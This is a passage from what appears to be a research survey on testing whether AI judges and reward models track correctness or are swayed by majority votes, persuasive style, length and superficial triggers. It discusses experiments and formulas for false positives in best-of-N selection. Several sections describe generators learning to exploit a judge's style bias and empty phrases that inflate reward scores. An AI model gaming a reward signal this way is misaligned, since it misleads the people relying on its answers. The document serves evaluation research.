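Drawing several pairs of candidates from one question doesn't solve the shortage, because the pairs share that question's peculiarities. Ma and Zhang calculate their margins of error by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's results together, and a test of a judge should do the same.

When every sample gives the same wrong answer, as in the unanimous medical errors that Wang and colleagues found, the test omits the question because it has no correct candidate, even though consensus is strongest there. A tester can include such questions by taking the correct candidate from another model, but that candidate may differ in style from the rest.

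### Majority-wrong questions are also harder

A judge that follows truth could still do worse on majority-wrong questions, because they tend to be harder. Two precautions reduce this problem.

The first is to show the judge exactly one correct and one incorrect candidate, as in the example. A judge that guesses is then right 50% of the time in both groups, however few correct candidates the generator wrote.

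The second is to match questions by how often the generator is right. Suppose the generator answers each of two questions correctly 30% of the time, so they are equally hard by this measure. On one, its wrong answers are scattered and none exceeds 10%, so the majority is right. On the other, half of all samples give the same wrong answer, so the majority is wrong. Over many such pairs, a judge that follows truth should be about equally accurate on both kinds of question, and lower accuracy where the majority is wrong would be evidence that it doesn't follow truth. The tester has to leave out questions that the generator answers correctly more than half the time, because the majority can't be wrong on them, so they have no match.

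The incorrect candidate must also be the most frequent wrong answer. If the correct answer has 30% of the votes and the tester pairs it with a wrong answer that has 5%, a judge that follows popularity will choose correctly even on a majority-wrong question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how misleading such pairs can be. He trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution to the error in 87.4% of pairs. But when the comparison included every possible error, the correct solution had only 59.0% of the total probability. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%, and would still prefer it in pairwise comparisons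 whenever the other 50% was divided among several errors.

Matching doesn't remove every difference. A wrong answer that half the samples give may be popular because it rests on a tempting mistake, and a judge may make the same mistake without relying on popularity. Another check is to pair the same correct candidate, on the same question, first with a common wrong answer and then with a rare one. Doing equally well on both pairs is good evidence that the judge follows truth. If it does worse against the common answer, either popularity or the tempting mistake could be the cause.

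### A regression on correctness and votes

A regression uses all the pairs at once. For candidates a and b, the log-odds that the judge prefers a are

β_truth (c_a − c_b) + β_votes (log v_a − log v_b) + β_style (s_a − s_b).

Here c is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, v is the share of the generator's samples that give the candidate's answer, and s measures style, which needs separate tests. A judge that follows truth should have a large β_truth and a β_votes near zero. A large β_votes with a β_truth near zero would suggest that the judge follows majority opinion.

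Suppose β_truth and β_votes are both 1 and the two answers are equal in style. When the answers are equally common, the judge chooses the correct one with probability σ(1), or 73%. When the wrong answer is four times as common, the log-odds are 1 − log 4 = −0.39 and the probability falls to 40%. The judge is more likely to choose the correct answer until the wrong one is more than e^(β_truth/β_votes), or 2.7, times as common.

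The tester can also apply a simplified regression to Judges A and B, with a majority term that is +1 when the majority is right and −1 when it is wrong. Judge A's coefficients are 1.73 for truth and 0 for the majority, while Judge B's are 1.59 and 2.30. Judge B has therefore learned nearly as much about truth as Judge A, but its preference for popular answers outweighs this on most questions where the majority is wrong.

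Removing that preference completely would lower Judge B's accuracy on these 1,000 questions to 83%. Halving the preference would instead raise accuracy to 87%. A majority that is right 80% of the time is useful evidence, so the best selector gives it some weight. Using a judge without the preference and adding the votes separately is still better, because the system's designers can then give the votes less weight on questions where the majority is often wrong.

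If one question supplies several pairs, the regression also needs a random term for that question. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a regression of this type to predict when an irrelevant cue changes a judge's verdict. The regression included the judge's confidence, whether the original verdict was correct, the relative length of the answers and a random term for each item. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a change.

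A positive β_votes doesn't prove that a judge uses popularity. A judge and a generator that started as copies of one model will often make the same mistakes, so the judge will prefer the generator's common wrong answers even if it checks each one only for correctness. To separate these explanations, an experiment must change the consensus while keeping the answers the same.

### Votes that the judge can see

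A judge can pick up a consensus from its training, or from its prompt if the prompt shows how many samples or people support each answer. If a judge scores each candidate separately and sees no counts, any consensus it follows must come from training.

To test whether displayed votes influence a judge, the tester keeps the candidate answers fixed and randomly assigns the vote counts shown beside them. The best pairs to use are those the judge gets right every time when no counts are shown. A judge that follows truth should still choose the right answer when the count favours the wrong one. If the judge changes its verdict in these cases more often than it does when the same prompt is repeated, it is following the votes.

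The judge must be able to check the pairs, because a judge with no other evidence is right to follow the votes. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, created such a case with invented warehouse and software records. He chose the true value of each record at random, showed a model three earlier reports that might be wrong, and asked which value to write down. The table gives the number of wrong answers in 96 attempts.

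| Wrong reports among the three | Wrong answers by GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong answers by GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| One | 2 | 32 |
| Two | 95 | 60 |
| Three | 96 | 90 |

GPT-4.1 mini follows the majority almost perfectly. The smaller model follows it less closely, but that doesn't suggest it tracks truth, because it gave eight wrong answers when all three reports were right. Neither model could have known the true value, so the experiment measures how models respond to votes but can't show that they prefer votes to better evidence.

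The experiment also shows a danger of feeding a judge's own verdicts back to it as votes. If a share x of earlier reports is wrong and the judge follows the majority of three random reports, its chance of being wrong is 3x² − 2x³. When 60% of the reports are wrong, that chance is 65%, so each new verdict tends to raise the share of wrong reports.

Research on *bandwagon bias* tests whether claims about majority opinion sway a model that judges answers. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) falsely told models that most people favoured the wrong answer. On four sets of human preferences, the average accuracy of five models fell by 17 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, fell from 73% to 37% on one set. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, average accuracy fell by at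 most four points.

Wang, Lou and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, and the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons on preference data. This seems to contradict their claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias. The small losses on factual questions may also be misleading. In chemistry, average accuracy stayed at 50%, yet 41% of the answers changed. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the models choose their words partly at random. Wang, Lou and colleagues ran each experiment three times but report only the averages, so readers can't tell how many.

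Lukassen and colleagues made that comparison. On 439 questions, they falsely claimed that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They also sent each original prompt twice, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the false claim. They counted a judge as biased only if the 95% interval for this difference lay entirely above five percentage points. None of the five language models from 2026 was biased by this standard, but five of the eight *typed decision models* were. Typed decision models, most of which are fine-tuned from language models, return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text.

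When shown an opinion, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond the changes seen on repetition alone, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Turning a language model into a judge may therefore make it more responsive to displayed opinion, but Lukassen and colleagues caution that their design can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the missing explanation or the request format. They left out reward models because several of their tests don't work on a model that scores each answer separately.

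Answers that a model gives consistently can also change when it sees opposing votes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 factual questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% after they added misleading context, such as other agents who agreed on a wrong answer. This drop seems extreme, because the same model's accuracy fell by roughly 18% to 29% in their main experiment, which used a single piece of interference. Accuracy fell further as the number of opposing agents grew, from 76% to 60% on facts where the model answered related questions inconsistently and from 90% to 80% where it answered them consistently. The model was answering questions rather than judging candidate answers, but the procedure would suit a judge.

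One proposed remedy is a second model that checks the verdict. In an example from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), GPT-4o mini chooses a shorter medical answer that 90% of people supposedly prefer. A trained bias detector points out that the other answer is more complete, and the judge changes its verdict. But part of the detector's argument is that smaller models are more likely to follow majorities, which would apply equally to a correct verdict. Tests of such a detector should therefore include cases where the displayed majority is right, and count how many correct verdicts the detector overturns. The simplest protection is to leave the votes out of the prompt.

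### Popular beliefs absorbed in training

Removing the votes does not remove beliefs that the judge learned from its training text. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, was an early attempt to measure such beliefs in language models. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful.

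To check whether the models were failing because of the form of the questions, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each, which turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the altered questions. This supports the idea that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly, because trouble with the wording should have affected both versions. The same pairs of questions can test a judge. A judge that follows truth should be about as accurate on the misconceptions as on the trivia, and a large gap would suggest that it has learned popular misconceptions.

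Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, to classify answers to these questions as true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had labeled. Its classifications matched the human labels on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training.

This is weak evidence that GPT-judge could recognise truth. It was trained on answers to the same questions, so it could have learned which misconception goes with each question and recognised it in new wording. It also agreed with the human labels on only 89.5% of the human participant's answers. Labelling every one of those answers true would have been more accurate, since 94% of them were true.

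The questions have other weaknesses as a test. They have been public since 2021, so a newer judge may have been trained on the answers. While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues removed candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which makes the set harder for GPT-3 than a random sample of misconceptions. An outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100 reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect the checker was wrong in some of those cases.

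### Building a corpus with a false majority

Misconceptions differ from other claims in many ways besides popularity, so even a careful comparison leaves some doubt about whether a judge follows truth or majority opinion. A constructed corpus removes most of this doubt because the researcher randomly chooses which true claims the text contradicts more often than it supports.

Krestnikov's corpora come close to this. In some of them, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one consistent false rule. When true and false solutions were equally common, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

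Random errors were much less misleading. With four different errors for each correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying the frequencies would give. A falsehood that many sources repeat in the same form is thus more dangerous than the same number of unrelated mistakes. The exception was a consistent false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Against this rule, the correct solution received 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result.

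These experiments measured language models and not judges trained from them. To test a judge, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Invent several thousand facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, with two versions of each. Choose the true version at random.
2. Write a corpus that repeats the false version four times as often for a random half of the facts, and the true version four times as often for the other half. Include one named source that is always right.
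3. Train a language model on the corpus, then train a judge from it with accurate labels for some of the facts.
4. Test the judge on the remaining facts, with one true and one false candidate for each.

Without the reliable source, nothing in the corpus would show which version of an arbitrary fact is true, so following the majority would be the only sensible choice, as it was with Gupta's records. With it, a judge that follows truth can learn from the labels which source to trust, and should then be about equally accurate on both halves of the test facts. Accuracy well above 50% on the facts where truth is common and well below 50% on the others would show that the judge follows the majority version it absorbed from the corpus. Accuracy near 50% on both halves would mean that it had learned to follow neither truth nor the majority.

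The researcher should also vary the share of labelled facts that are outvoted. If none are, popularity predicts every label, so training does not favour the reliable source over the majority. Popularity stops being predictive when the share reaches half. Developers could use the share at which the judge stops following the majority to decide how many questions with wrong majority answers to include in their training data.

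### Labels that are wrong on one kind of question

A judge may also learn the shared mistakes of the people who label its training data. Researchers can test for this by training one judge with reversed labels on one class of question, such as probability problems, and a second judge with the same number of wrong labels spread at random over all questions. They then test both judges against accurate labels. A judge that follows truth should do about equally well on probability problems with either set of training labels, while one that follows the labellers should prefer wrong answers to those problems when trained on the reversed labels.

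A judge that recognises a class of questions and fits its labels perfectly starts to prefer incorrect answers once more than half the labels in that class are wrong, as happens when labellers share a misconception. If a judge still chooses correctly when 60% or 70% are wrong, it must be using something other than those labels, such as checking methods it learned from other questions.

A judge could also pass because it can't recognise the mislabelled class. If probability problems make up 10% of the data and all their labels are wrong, a judge that treats every question alike is in effect trained on labels that are 90% accurate. It then scores correct answers 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, including on probability problems. To rule this out, the tester can train a small classifier to identify the class from the questions. If the classifier fails, passing the test is little evidence that the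 judge follows truth.

Wrong labels that share a pattern do more harm than the same number of random ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports an experiment on generators trained with reinforcement learning. Reversing the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones made the errors push training in a common direction. A measure of this agreement across questions was between 0.042 and 0.048, compared with at most 0.0014 for random reversals and 0.0079 for the training signal from accurate labels. Errors in majority-vote labels were specific to each question, so they didn't add up in the same way. The experiment did not train judges, but a judge that learns from patterned errors may be affected similarly.

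### What adversarially trained judges still have to show

No one appears to have published results from any of these tests on an adversarially trained judge. Such results would be easy to miss, because papers often put breakdowns by vote share in an appendix. The two closest experiments, the balanced pools of Kirchner and colleagues and the knockout tournaments of Cai and colleagues, don't separate correctness from popularity.

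The two-group comparison and the regression would take little extra work, since they need only the stored candidates, their scores and an answer key. Prover-verifier games are a good place to start because they produce a new judge in every round. If each judge scored the same set of majority-wrong and majority-right pairs, the regression would show how reliance on correctness and on votes changes between rounds. A rising β_truth and a falling β_votes would support the claim that training on convincing wrong answers teaches a judge to check correctness. If accuracy rises only on majority-right pairs, the later judges have become better at following the majority.

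## Testing whether a judge follows truth or style

True answers tend to be better written as well as more popular, so a judge can also score well by following style. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, describe an early case. They trained a network to tell human email replies from those generated by the model behind Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short replies. The network was right 62.5% of the time. Its scores rose strongly with length, and it favoured long replies even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, it gave higher scores to rarer wording, such as "Ya" over "Yes".

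The generator produced too many short, stock replies, so length and unusual wording were evidence of a human author. If people answered "Yes" to 10% of emails and the generator did so for 20%, an optimal discriminator would give "Yes" a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33. If people wrote "Ya" 1% of the time and the generator 0.5%, "Ya" would score 0.67. One email asked whether the recipient was going to a party, and both scores would be the same whether or not he was going.

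### How style comes to predict the label

Correctness labels don't prevent this if the correct answers in the training data are also longer or tidier. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) points out that test sets often take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a judge can succeed by recognising which model wrote each answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) notes that language models used as judges often favour their own answers.

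Preference labels can also reward confidence directly. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to be reminded in 30 minutes to buy milk. One answer explains that a language model has no sense of elapsed time and offers help with setting an alarm. The other is "Sure, I'll remind you", which is false unless the model has access to a timer. Four of seven people and 11 of 21 language models preferred the promise, and everyone found it more direct.

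Each of these shortcuts has a different symptom:

- with length, the score rises when someone adds words but no information;
- with confidence, removing the hedges from a wrong answer raises its score;
- with formatting, the verdict changes when someone strips out headings and bullet points;
- with one model's habits, accuracy falls when both candidates come from the same model.

Judges trained on approval can be poor at recognising correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four reward models that differed only in their preference data, and their average accuracies ranged from 52.2% to 60.1%, where guessing would score 50%. The model trained on votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, scored lowest. Generators trained with reward models that were less biased towards style also relied less on style, though this pattern rests on only four models. It suggests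 that generators pick up a judge's bias towards style, which would make their wrong answers more convincing. A direct test would compare how many of a generator's wrong answers people accept before and after it is trained on approval.

### Four versions of each answer

To separate style from correctness, a tester can write plain and persuasive versions of a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives four comparisons. The styles match in two, only the correct answer is written persuasively in one, and only the incorrect answer is written persuasively in the other.

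The table shows two invented judges. Judge C ignores style. Judge D's log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 1 when the styles match, 3 when the correct answer is more persuasive, and −1 when the wrong answer is. The second column gives made-up shares for each kind of pair in an ordinary test set.

| Pair | Share of ordinary pairs | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer persuasive, wrong answer plain | 70% | 86% | 95% |
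| Same style | 25% | 86% | 73% |
| Correct answer plain, wrong answer persuasive | 5% | 86% | 27% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the four comparisons, equally weighted | | 86% | 67% |

The judges were indistinguishable on ordinary pairs, but the third row shows that Judge D usually chooses a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one.

The tester should look at all the rows, because a judge that just prefers plain writing would do very well on the third. The same person or model should rewrite both the correct and the incorrect answer. Someone should then check that the rewrites kept the original claims, because a summary can easily leave out the one sentence that contained the error.

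### What style-controlled tests have found

RM-Bench extends this design to three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, calls the order of these styles "style rank". The set covers about 1,300 questions in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including the wrong ones. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which people then checked. For mathematics and programming, they sampled solutions until they had a right one and a wrong one.

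The table gives results for four of the nearly 40 models tested. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracies, on the same log-odds scale used for Judge D. On that scale, Judge D's values would be 1 for truth and 2 for style.

| Model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Weight on truth | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
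| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On those pairs it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR scored best on those pairs, even though it gives truth the least weight of the four models, partly because it slightly prefers plain answers.

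Answers in the same style are not perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a judge that favors longer answers is at a disadvantage even on "same style" pairs. In mathematics, the averages are 504 and 500.

Some newer judges are much less swayed by style. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 RM-Bench questions, with the answers in every combination of styles and in both orders. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 91.8% when the styles matched to 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The accuracy of JEV, a commercial typed decision model, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a successor to the Skywork model in the table, scored 70.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so these judges may have seen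 some of it in training.

JEV's confidence gave some warning of these mistakes, but it was less reliable than usual. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV erred on 23.4% of all verdicts and on 7.9% of those with at least 90% confidence. When the correct answer was more elaborate, the error rate at that confidence was 1.5%. If a system accepted confident verdicts and sent the rest to a stronger judge, that judge would review most of the errors caused by elaborate wrong answers. The system would still accept wrong verdicts more often on these pairs than on easy ones.

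Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench also controls style, by having GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect answer to each of 350 difficult questions, so the writer's habits can't identify the correct one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 94.0% on the older RewardBench collection, scored only 71.1% on JudgeBench in Li and colleagues' tests. Losing the style cues may explain part of the drop, but JudgeBench questions also require more reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on RewardBench and 93.1% on JudgeBench. JEV chose the longer answer in 46% of the JudgeBench pairs with unequal lengths, and the longer answer was correct in 50%, so a preference for length doesn't explain its errors.

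A judge can score high on a general test and still be swayed by style. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 questions, most with one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on it. Li and colleagues found that this judge beat both GPT-6 Astra and JEV on a sample of 100 of these questions, although it was the worst of the three at resisting elaborate wrong answers. The labels for factual questions in RewardBench 2 come from two language models that had to agree, so a judge that shares their mistakes is marked correct for them.

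It is also unclear how well such scores predict a judge's usefulness for training a generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. For RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores and results after training, but the p-value was 0.07, so this could be due to chance.

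### Changing one fact, or everything else

A *minimal edit* changes one fact and leaves the rest of the answer alone. RM-Bench includes the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and a copy that says "entanglement" instead. One reward model scored the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong version also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66. The empty remark raised the score by 0.19, 19 times as much as getting the fact right.

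Planting an error in an answer can leave clues in the wording. "Entanglement" may simply be a less likely word in a sentence about the cat, so a judge could reject it without using any physics. To reduce this problem, the tester can also take wrong answers that a generator wrote and correct one fact in each. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored 99% to 100% on RewardBench's programming pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text. On JudgeBench's programming problems, where a judge has to trace what the code does, JEV scored 21.4 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

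The remark about paradox is an example of a *superficial trigger*, an addition that raises the score without improving the answer. To test for triggers, the tester adds several kinds of uninformative text to wrong answers and measures how much the false-positive rate rises. Some kinds should be absent from the judge's training data, because a judge that has learned to ignore one trigger may still respond to another. Adversarial searches like those of Bukharin and colleagues can find triggers that a tester wouldn't think of.

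Paraphrases test the opposite requirement, that the score should hardly change when an answer's wording, order and length change but its facts stay the same. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and rewording shifts each score randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. The judge then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so 76% of the time.

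RewardBench 2 makes a similar comparison with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A tester can apply the same check to paraphrases. A tester also needs to paraphrase the judge's instructions. JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 when Li and colleagues reworded the instructions.

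### Baselines that can't check the answer

A *style-only baseline* is a small model that uses an answer's length, number of headings, hedging words and similar features, but not its content. If it identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, a judge's score of 85% on the same pairs is little evidence that the judge follows truth rather than style. Any rule based only on whether an answer's style is plain or persuasive scores exactly 50% across all four comparisons in the two-by-two design.

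Cao and colleagues' results show why this baseline is needed. They asked 21 language models to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, then fitted weights that combined these comparisons into a verdict. One of their datasets contained only RM-Bench pairs with a plain correct answer and an elaborate wrong one. On held-out pairs, the fitted weights raised average accuracy from 65.05% to 94.44%, and one model's accuracy rose from 29.7% to 94.1%.

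Only the weights had changed, so the models had not become better at finding errors. In these pairs the longer answer was correct 3.8% of the time, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score about 96%. Cao and colleagues also consider the difference in style a plausible explanation. A developer who trains or tunes a judge only on persuasive wrong answers may therefore teach it to prefer plain answers.

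An *answer-only baseline* scores the candidates without the question. If the answers are numbers, it should do no better than guessing. It is less informative when an answer restates the question, as in the sentence about Schrödinger's cat, because a model that knows physics can check the claim without seeing the question. In that case the tester can use the same two answers for two questions. "Superposition" is correct for a question about the cat, and "entanglement" is correct for one about particles whose states are linked. A judge that ignores the question would pick the same answer both times and score 50%.

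These baselines can also expose mistakes in the test set. Tan and colleagues found that automatic marking had rejected some correct answers because of minor formatting differences. A judge could have picked the answer marked correct in such pairs by noticing the format. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini mark the answers as well, and removed those on which the two methods disagreed.

### Answers from an unfamiliar generator

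A judge that has learned one generator's habits should do worse on answers from another. The test is to leave one generator out of training and compare the judge's accuracy on that generator's answers with its accuracy on answers from the generators used in training. Each pair should again contain one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

Pairs from two different generators allow a sharper test. If the stronger model usually wrote the correct answer in the training pairs, the tester can pair a correct answer from the weaker model with a wrong one from the stronger model. A judge that relies on recognising which model wrote each answer will tend to choose the wrong answer.

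The Smart Reply discriminator would probably fail such a test. It learned to favour long replies because its generator wrote short ones, and would have learned to favour short replies if its generator had written long ones. Kannan and Vinyals suggest evaluating each new system with discriminators from several research groups, which would help if those discriminators had been trained against generators with different weaknesses.

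RewardBench 2 found that training a generator with a reward model from a different model family could give much worse results, even when the reward model had a high test score. This is a reason to test a judge on the generator it will be used with. The finding doesn't show that the reward model had learned one family's style, and selection among fixed candidates may suffer less.

### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

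*Length control* subtracts a multiple of an answer's length from its score. The multiple should come from comparing equally correct answers. If it comes from all answers, and correct ones tend to be longer, the subtraction also removes part of the judge's preference for correctness. One correction won't suit every dataset. Cao and colleagues found that the answers people or models preferred were more verbose in one collection, while the correct answers were less verbose in another. Length control also doesn't correct for a confident tone.

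*Style-matched training pairs* give the judge correct and incorrect answers in every style, so style no longer predicts the label. This addresses the cause of the problem, but only for the styles that the developer thought to include. If a model rewrites the answers to match their styles, it may leave its own habits in the text. Sampling both answers from one model avoids the rewriting, but the correct answers may still differ in style from the wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues had this problem when their helpful and sneaky roles began to differ in style.

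*Restricting the input* hides the style from the judge. Damani and colleagues did this by showing the judge short descriptions of stories instead of the stories, and a judge of mathematics can be shown only the final answers. But hiding the working also hides any errors in it, and the person or model writing the descriptions may miss an error or be swayed by style too.

Cao and colleagues' weighted attributes restrict the judge in this way, because the final verdict depends only on the 87 comparisons. On JudgeBench, where style is weakly related to correctness, the method lowered average accuracy from 73.2% to 70.9%. The accuracy of Kimi K3, the best judge on that set, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The attributes included correctness, but adding up separate comparisons lost information that the judge had used in its overall verdict.

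A judge that gives separate scores for correctness and style may still mix the two. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined the correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-340B-Reward. The correctness scores separated right from wrong answers in safety, where a refusal looks very different from a harmful reply. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

### When style is evidence

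Tan and colleagues argue that style should count only when two answers both follow the instructions and are equally correct. This rule makes sense for someone who knows which answers are correct. But a judge is often unsure, and style can then be evidence of correctness.

Without its preference for style, Judge D would be right 73% of the time on every kind of pair. Its accuracy would rise from 27% to 73% on persuasive wrong answers but fall from 86% to 73% on the ordinary test set. The preference raises overall accuracy as long as the wrong answer is the more persuasive one in less than about a third of the pairs that differ in style. Training a generator on the judge's score can push that share above a third, because a confident tone and neat headings are easy to add to a wrong answer.

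Other features are harder to fake. Detailed working gives a judge something to check, which may justify some of the preference for longer answers in RM-Bench. In mathematics, the concise correct solutions average 319 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 720, so the judge sees much less working for the correct answers. Hedging is also useful evidence if a generator hedges more often when it is wrong. A developer can test whether a feature deserves weight by having the generator add it to its own wrong answers. If those answers then look as reliable as the correct ones, the feature will stop being useful once the generator is rewarded for adding it.

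## What happens when the judge chooses among many candidates

A judge that resists persuasive style can still choose badly when it has many candidates. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it also contains more wrong ones, and overrating just one of them can lead the judge to select it.

### Accepting the first good answer

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system returns one that it accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. A random candidate is correct and accepted with probability p·t, and incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − p)·f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

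p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose 5% of the candidates for a hard question are correct (p = 0.05), and the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). The judge gives the right verdict on 95% of candidates, but only 49% of the answers it accepts are correct, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1. If half the candidates were correct, 95% of accepted answers would be correct. On the hard question, lowering f to 0.01 raises the share of accepted answers that are correct to 83%, while raising t to 1 raises it only to 51%.

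Drawing new candidates until the judge accepts one doesn't raise this accuracy, because every new candidate has the same p, t and f. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for N candidates. If the system picks at random among the accepted ones, and fails when there are none, it returns a correct answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = p·t and s = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

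The first factor is the accuracy of an accepted answer, which doesn't change as N grows. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Candidates | Coverage | Correct answer returned, f = 0.05 | Correct answer returned, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% | 78% |
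| 100 | 99% | 49% | 82% |

For accepted answers to be right 99% of the time, the judge could accept only about one in 2,100 wrong candidates. Testing it on 1,000 wrong candidates can't establish a rate that low. Even if it accepted none of them, its false-positive rate could still be 0.3%, and then 94% of accepted answers would be right.

### How more attempts can do harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. The unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, served as the judge, and much more thorough tests determined which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often than those written by stronger models. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by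 GPT-4o, so these models could not match it however many programs they wrote.

Iyengar found that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This trend looks opposite to the one Stroebl and colleagues found because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program 90% of the time and the weak model 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. By the formula, 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are then correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's, despite GPT-4o's higher false-positive rate. Because the judge's false-positive rate can change with the generator, a developer who switches to a stronger generator should measure it again.

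Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were wrong more often as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose p is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for both halves. After one attempt, 86% of the accepted answers are correct, because most of them are answers to easy questions. With unlimited attempts, the judge eventually accepts an answer to every hard question too, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 55%.

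The share of all questions answered correctly still rises, from 23% to 55%, so the extra attempts are worthwhile if wrong answers carry no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts in this example is two. With the same penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even when sampling was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

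### When errors are not independent

The formula treats the candidates for a question as independent and uses rates specific to that question. Rates averaged across questions can give a badly wrong forecast. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at MATH problems. If all problems were equally hard, its coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. The real figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

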